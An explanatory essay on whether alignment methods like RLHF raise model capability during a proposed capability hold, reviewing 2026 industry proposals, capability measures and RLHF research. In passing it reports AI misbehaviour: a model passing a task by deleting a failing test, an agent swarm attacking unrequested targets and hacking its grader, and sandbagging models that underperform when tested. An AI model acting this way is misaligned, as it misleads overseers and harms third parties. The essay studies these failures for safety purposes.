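# Alignment techniques that also raise capability during a capability hold

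## What a capability hold is and why alignment research would continue during one

A capability hold is a period in which AI developers keep their strongest systems below a set level of capability, either by agreement or because a government requires it. People who favour a hold want the time mainly for alignment research, the effort to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. They think these systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that a hold would let that ability catch up.

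A difficulty with this plan is that some of the best-known alignment techniques have also made models more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer and helped turn raw text predictors into products such as ChatGPT. If alignment research generally has this effect, a hold that allows it would let capability keep rising. Whether this has to happen depends a good deal on how developers train models and when in the process they do alignment work.

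### How developers train a model

A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives an enormous quantity of text and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and computes the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. The loss is close to zero if the network was confident and right, and large if it was confident and wrong. An algorithm nudges all the weights in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then repeats the process for trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar, chemistry and Python without being taught them as subjects, because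 they make the next token easier to predict.

A pretrained model only predicts text. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with four more quiz questions, since quiz questions often come in lists. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions or carries out tasks. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is the same prediction exercise on a much smaller collection of good answers. Rounds of reinforcement learning usually come next. During post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and admit uncertainty. They also teach it to write better code and use software tools, so most alignment training happens alongside training for skill.

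Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix a bug, and the grader is a program that runs the project's tests. Two attempts pass and score 1, and the other two fail and score 0. The average is 0.5, so the algorithm scales its update by +0.5 for each passing attempt and −0.5 for each failing one. In RLHF, the grader is a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. The rest of the procedure can stay the same.

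### What alignment research is for

Suppose that one of the two passing attempts fixed the bug and the other deleted the failing test. Training reinforces both equally, so it has worked as designed but made the model a little more likely to cheat. Much of alignment research deals with this gap between what a grader rewards and what the developer wanted. Some of it changes the training, such as by building graders that are harder to fool. Some of it checks the result by testing models for deception, monitoring what agents do, or examining a network's internal workings for signs of what it is computing.

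In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a much larger failure. In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack into the grader evaluating it. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment, which he thinks could within 6 to 12 months take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. This is one executive's forecast, and the incident happened at a rival company, though he adds that similar, less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

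He treats the danger as the product of how capable a system is and how badly its behaviour departs from what people intended. Alignment research aims to reduce that departure while a hold limits capability.

### What a hold would limit, and what it would leave alone

Suppose developers agreed that no model may exceed the ability of the best one on sale today. They could still sell, study and retrain that model, use it to run experiments, and train new models that stayed within the limit. A hold therefore differs from a halt in training, which stops training regardless of the models' ability, and from a slowdown, which lets ability rise without limit but more slowly.

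A capability hold is worthwhile only if researchers use the time to improve alignment methods. Otherwise, developers would face the same risks some months later. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to slow AI had this weakness, because models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying alignment on them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly.

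Current models can also do some alignment research. A system that writes software and runs experiments can help build tests, search for flaws in other models and try out training methods, with many copies working at once. This is the basis for timing a hold to begin when AI is good enough to speed up alignment research but not yet so capable that one failure would be a catastrophe. Developers would use the AI they have for this research and build nothing more dangerous until they had made progress. If the hold came too early, the available models would be poor research assistants and too unlike later systems to be good subjects of study. A late hold would leave researchers relying on systems they had reason to fear.

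### Proposals from 2026

By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies were making proposals of this general kind. *Anthropic Says Leading AI Labs May Need to Hit the Brakes* (2026) reports that in June researchers at the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (work on the most capable models). The researchers wanted alignment research, and society more broadly, to be able to keep up.

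Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capability. One was the swarm incident. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He laid out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that someone can verify its commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
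- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as joining the call the same day. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also said he agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

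Amodei was asking for capability to grow more slowly, not to stop at a fixed level. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) more bluntly called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. But one of his proposals for legislation comes close to a hold. He wants to stop companies from training or releasing a model that passes a set level of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Under such a rule, capability would stay below the threshold until safety caught up, however long that took.

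Anthropic also took two steps of its own. First, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said the delay would grow if he was not satisfied with safety progress by then. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him explaining that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called this short delay "substantial" in an industry where American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. Second, the company waits 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

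Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should become relative to people. They also proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits can loosen over time as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows and as human abilities grow.

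This is closer to a capability hold than Amodei's pacing is, because it limits the level of capability rather than the speed of progress. Altman and Brockman also gave a reason for limits that would apply even if AI were perfectly aligned, writing that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On that view, better alignment can justify raising the limit but not removing it.

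Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they suggested perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) as a yardstick and said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That seems too quick, because a limit that moves only when developers have met a hard condition can constrain them for a long time. But Downes has a point as long as the companies decide when they have met it.

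A capability hold makes time for alignment research, which is also a large part of what would allow the capability limit to rise. No developer could sensibly stop that research during the hold, so it matters whether the research itself pushes models toward the limit.

### The argument in five premises

The case that it does, and that it must, can take the following form.

1. The capability that a hold limits includes something that alignment training changes.
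2. The leading alignment techniques raise that capability.
3. Alignment work that does not raise it cannot do the job alone.
4. The gains are large even when developers stop all other capability research.
5. Those gains weaken the hold.

*Conclusion:* alignment research undermines the very hold that was supposed to make room for it.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, if researchers could do the whole job with methods that don't raise capability, they could avoid the conflict by using only those methods. If the capability gains were real but tiny, a hold could allow for them.

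Premises 2 and 4 are mainly empirical. Researchers can test whether a technique raises capability by training the same model with and without it and comparing the two. The size of the gains during a hold is harder to establish, because nearly all the evidence comes from years when every other kind of capability research continued at full speed. Describing the gains as "large" also requires a unit, such as months of ordinary progress.

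Premise 1 depends mostly on how a treaty defines capability. If the treaty limited only how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, RLHF could not breach it, because RLHF starts after that point. If it limited scores on a software engineering test, RLHF might breach it. The treaty also has to specify whether a technique that only brings out an ability the model already had counts as raising capability.

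Premise 3 is partly a forecast about research that nobody has done yet and partly a matter of how "the job" is defined. Catching today's models when they cheat on tests is a smaller job than making a system trustworthy when it is far more capable than the people checking it, and methods that work for the first may fail at the second.

Premise 5 depends on what the hold is for. If the hold is meant to keep measured capability from rising, any rise weakens it by definition. If it is meant to keep danger from growing, someone has to find out whether a more capable and better aligned model is more or less dangerous than the one it replaces.

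## What counts as capability: latent ability, measured performance and usefulness

Premise 1, that a hold limits something alignment training changes, depends on what "capability" means. People use the word for at least three things.

- *Latent ability* is what a model could do under the best available prompting, sampling or light training.
- *Measured performance* is the score a model gets on a set of tasks under fixed conditions, such as one attempt per problem and no internet access.
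- *Usefulness* is what the model is worth to a buyer. It depends on performance, but also on price, speed and how pleasant the model is to work with.

Latent ability, measured performance and usefulness usually rise together, but one can change without the others. A price cut makes a model more useful without changing what it can do. A pretrained model that responds to a quiz question with more quiz questions may contain nearly all the knowledge the finished assistant will have, but it would fail most tests and few people would pay for it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge and post-training as the stage that makes that knowledge accessible. Since most alignment training happens in post-training, it could in principle raise performance and usefulness without changing latent ability.

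A model may be able to do much more than it shows by default. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning. They worked out that, for most of these techniques, pretraining would have needed more than five times as much computing power to produce the same improvement on a benchmark.

### Three cases

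Training a model to stop refusing harmless requests makes it more useful to customers but doesn't change its latent ability. For example, a model might refuse to tell a user how to kill a process on a Linux server because of the word "kill", even though it would have given the command if the user had rephrased the question. After the training, scores on mathematics and programming tests barely move, because those tests contain few questions the model would have refused. Scores on a cybersecurity test may rise, since a refusal there counts as a wrong answer.

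Suppose a model has been underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It can solve 80% of the problems on a programming test but deliberately fails half of those, so it scores 40%. The developer notices and trains it to try, and its score rises to 80%. If the hold had limited scores on that test to 60%, the developer would have broken the hold by fixing a serious alignment failure. If the hold had limited latent ability instead, the model would have been over the limit before the training, which would only have revealed the violation. A limit on measured performance therefore gives developers a reason not to look for sandbagging.

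The last model has just finished pretraining and can translate French only when the prompt gives several French sentences with their English versions, followed by one for it to translate. After training on instructions, it translates when asked. A test that includes worked examples in the prompt will show little change, but one that only asks for a translation will show a large gain.

| What training changes | Breaches a limit on latent ability? | Breaches a limit on performance? | Breaches a limit on usefulness? |
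|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops refusing harmless requests | No | Only on tests with questions it used to refuse | Yes |
| The model stops underperforming on purpose | No, though it may have been over the limit already | Yes | Yes, if it also held back in ordinary use |
| The model follows instructions it could already carry out | No | Yes, if the test gives plain instructions | Yes |

A limit on usefulness would be odd, because a developer could breach it by cutting prices, so the practical choice is between limiting latent ability and limiting measured performance. If the hold limits latent ability, it permits all three kinds of alignment training, and premise 1 looks false. But this result depends on the assumption that training brings out an ability the model already had, which someone would have to check for a real model.

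### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or elicits it

Most experiments on this question use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades each attempt by checking a mathematical answer or running code. The results are also indirect evidence about RLHF, because it differs mainly in its grader.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

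pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. So the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) is ordinary measured performance, and the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) estimates latent ability when k is large.

The main experiment tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a LLaMA 3.1 model with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-weight model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tracked one model during training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. The model had become more reliable on problems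 it could already solve, but no longer solved some that it used to solve occasionally.

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. The untrained model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

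The training procedure may explain why this happens. If all four attempts at fixing a bug fail, the average score is zero and every attempt matches it, so the weights do not change and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this explanation and adds that training can also make the model lose rare solutions by making its attempts more alike. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, avoids the first problem because the solutions come from outside. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, a distilled model scored well above its untrained counterpart at every number of attempts.

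Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite result in *ProRL*, also from 2025. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, with measures to keep the training from stalling. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts it got. They argue that earlier experiments had stopped too soon.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple subtasks lets a model combine them into solutions it never produced before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so no practical test would find the ability. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 12% of the time. The model could already do each step some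 of the time, but for any practical purpose it has gained a new ability.

The most detailed follow-up, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tried to find where the gains come from. It used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, whose success rate on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. The untrained model wrote each solution, but wherever the trained model preferred a different next token, the researchers substituted that token. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%.

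These numbers favour elicitation, because the hybrid did nearly as well as the trained model even though the untrained model wrote 96% of each solution. But a few tokens can decide which method a solution uses, and Zhang and colleagues could not get most of the gain without the trained model's choices. Neither sampling more heavily from the untrained model's most likely solutions nor inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules helped on these problems. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so some of the variety that training removes still helped.

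The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that a model's range can both shrink and expand, at different stages of training. That fits the results so far, in which short runs on narrow tasks mostly elicit existing ability and long runs on varied tasks can add new ability. If that pattern holds, training at leading companies is more likely to add ability than Yue and colleagues' experiments suggest, because it uses far more reinforcement learning on many more kinds of task. All of these experiments used small models, and none tested alignment training itself.

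Part of the disagreement is also about how many attempts should count. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. A treaty that limited latent ability would therefore have to state a budget, for example 256 attempts and a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Anything the model could do within that budget at the start of the hold would count as elicited, and anything else as new.

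### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Measuring latent ability in this way takes a lot of testing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing limits on a number that developers already compute in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay published on November 22, a week before Altman and Brockman's proposal. Pachocki argues that most of the techniques developers use are ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, a measure of pretraining will track latent ability whatever developers do afterwards.

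That measure is pretraining loss on text that the model did not see in training. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Perplexity is e^L, so L also goes by the name log-perplexity. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, their average is 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. Roughly speaking, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two equally likely tokens each time.

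OpenAI measures this on code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

He wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Like Altman and Brockman, he did not specify a level for the first limit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Loss is attractive partly because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they would know about a dangerous model early. It also remains informative as models improve, whereas a benchmark stops being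 informative once models get everything right.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that the faster fall may reflect a backlog more than a new pace of research. According to gw, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then made two years of progress at once.

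Measured performance can improve while loss stays nearly flat, which matters for defining capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, accelerated by 90% in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

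In 2026 the mismatch went the other way: loss fell much faster, but capability indices showed no comparable break in trend. METR researchers have suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a benchmark usually lets a model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but in both periods loss was a poor guide to how fast performance was rising.

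### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. He supported this with loss figures and scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported these figures and scores in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

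| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that the two companies' losses are not comparable because each company tests on its own code. Within OpenAI, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o on the index with practically the same loss, and within Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 10 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For scale, the step from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in 2026 was 4.7 points, although a point may represent more progress at some levels of the index than at others. A loss limit of 0.88 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

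The performance gap between GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 and o3 combines the effects of training and thinking time, because o1 and o3 also spend much longer on each answer. The training was also mostly not alignment training, since the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models mainly rewards right answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The figures still show that a developer can raise performance a long way under a fixed loss limit. They don't show whether the gains are new ability or elicited ability, and a limit on loss would allow both.

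Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make loss look worse than it is. According to 机器之心, he says they could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls at the end of pretraining, or test on data in an unfamiliar format. Neither has to harm the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. He argues that a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to look weak on a performance index. That seems right about developers, but sandbagging is an exception. A model that underperforms only when it recognises a test would score low and still be a good product, and the developer might not know.

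His third concern is that if a hold capped pretraining, companies would respond by putting more reinforcement learning on top of smaller pretrained models, and might even slip ordinary text prediction into that later stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) draws out a related problem from Kaplan's article, that companies could use the hold to find better ways to train models.

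Kaplan thinks this shift could make models more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a grading mistake in one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people wanted. He also compared four Claude models that went through the same post-training, using an automated audit in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The scores improved as the pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would outside a test.

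Stronger pretrained models also pose a risk because they can do more without writing out the reasoning that monitors need to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. He would keep loss as an early warning alongside other measures.

### What each kind of limit would cover

If a hold limits only pretraining loss, premise 1 is false, because nearly all alignment training happens after pretraining. But reinforcement learning for programming, hacking or AI research also happens then. Such a hold would let developers do as much alignment research as they liked, but it would not stop the kind of progress that took OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3.

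Limits on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, have a similar weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs. California's and New York's AI laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but by late 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less.

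If the hold limits performance, premise 1 is true. Such a limit covers all gains from reinforcement learning, whatever their purpose, so a developer could use up the allowance by making a model follow instructions better. The rules would also have to specify the test conditions, since the same model scores differently with more attempts, better tools or more time to think.

A limit on performance under strong elicitation would fall in between. Before the hold began, evaluators would fine-tune and prompt each model to get the best results they could within a set budget, and the limit would apply to those results. Teaching the model to stop refusing, to try or to follow instructions would then count little against the limit, because the evaluators would already have measured the abilities this training brings out. Training that added new ability would still count. The weakness of this approach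 is that it depends on the evaluators' skill. If they missed an ability at the start, later alignment training that brought it out would look like a capability gain.

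## How reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more useful

RLHF is the main historical evidence for premise 2, that the leading alignment techniques raise capability. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up in 2017, partly because they worried about AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended. By 2023 it was part of the training of GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) called it the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models. RLHF clearly made models more useful, but it had a smaller and less consistent effect on measured performance, raising some scores and lowering others.

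### How RLHF works

RLHF on a language model usually starts after some supervised fine-tuning. The developer first collects comparisons by having the model write two or more answers to the same prompt and asking a human rater to pick the best one.

The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Its training assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

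P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns pairwise choices into scores. Chess ratings work in a similar way. If responses A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a rater prefers A is 0.5. If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has a reward of 1.0, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73.

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the training algorithm adjusts the rewards more to match the choice. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model can predict people's choices between answers nobody has rated, though far from perfectly.

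The last step is reinforcement learning with the reward model as the grader. The training adjusts the language model's weights to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.02 and an answer with a reward of 2.0 has become a thousand times as likely as at the start. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the penalty is about 0.14 and lowers the reward to about 1.86. The logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), averaged over the model's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

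The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what people want. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with progressively weaker penalties and asked raters to judge their summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, raters liked them less even as the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually higher predicted rewards went with worse summaries. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. It also helps prevent the model from giving nearly the same answer every time.

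### Robots and video games

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table. A programmer could write a formula that roughly captures a clean table, but the robot might then satisfy the formula without doing what the programmer wanted. They link this difficulty to concerns that the objectives of AI systems may be misaligned with human values. Their solution was to show people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and ask which behaviour was better.

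"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested whether an algorithm could learn from people's comparisons of short clips of its behavior. The test tasks already had a reward, but it was hidden from the algorithm and used only to measure the results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the system learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the standard algorithm trained on the true reward, because that algorithm rarely overtook another car by trial and error, while the raters also rewarded getting closer to overtaking.

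Christiano and colleagues then trained behaviours that had no reward function. A simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

These systems started with random weights, so RLHF gave them new skills rather than bringing out hidden ones. RLHF was interesting for safety because it offered a way to tell a machine what you want when you can't write it down. That also made it possible to train machines to do things that nobody could train before. Language models differ because they have already learned a great deal from pretraining when RLHF begins.

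### Summaries

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, training them to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They thought the usual approach, supervised fine-tuning on summaries written by people, had a basic flaw because its loss does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from harmless ones, such as using a different synonym. Raters who compare whole summaries can make that distinction.

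Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-weight RLHF model's summaries to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Some of the improvement came from the RLHF models having learned to write longer summaries. After a correction for length, raters still preferred a larger RLHF model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. That larger model was fine-tuned only on Reddit posts, but it summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

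All of this evidence consists of human judgements, but they reflect more than preference, because the task was to write a good summary and a careful reader is the best available test of one. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, an automatic score based on overlapping words, did no better than chance when both summaries came from an RLHF model, agreeing with raters only about half the time.

### InstructGPT

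*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) turned RLHF into a commercial technique. The researchers started with GPT-3, a pretrained model that could do many tasks if users found the right prompt. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own answers, mostly to prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

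The resulting models, called InstructGPT, came in three sizes. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples of following instructions, so better prompting could have closed part of the gap without further training.

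RLHF also took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second.

| Stage of training for the 175-billion-weight model | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 |
| RLHF | 60 |

Fine-tuning and RLHF together used less than 2% as much computing power as pretraining, and they made raters like the model's outputs more than making the model a hundred times larger did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. During a hold, a developer that could not start another large pretraining run could still run many rounds of training on this scale.

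The preference for the 1.3-billion-weight model is a limited measure of capability. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Raters will prefer a small model that produces the requested story to a large one that doesn't, even if the large one can answer far more factual questions correctly. So the result doesn't show that RLHF raises scores on a mathematics or biology test as much as a hundredfold increase in size would.

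### The benchmarks that got worse

On several standard benchmarks, RLHF made GPT-3 worse. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance that comes from aligning a model. They repaired much of the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. This added a term to the training objective:

γ × E[ln π(x)]

Here x is a piece of text from the pretraining data, E is the average over such texts, and γ sets how much the term counts. The model therefore had to keep predicting ordinary text well while it learned to score highly on the reward model. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-weight models when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Higher scores are better on every benchmark, but the scales differ.

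| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage, often with numbers) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The repair was incomplete. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the drift penalty β to a hundred times its usual value did not restore the lost scores either, and it greatly reduced the reward the model earned.

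Ouyang and colleagues had a safety reason for wanting to recover the lost scores. If alignment made models worse at tasks people cared about, developers would have an incentive to use unaligned ones. During a hold, researchers might improve a technique's effect on performance for the same reason, to encourage other developers to adopt it.

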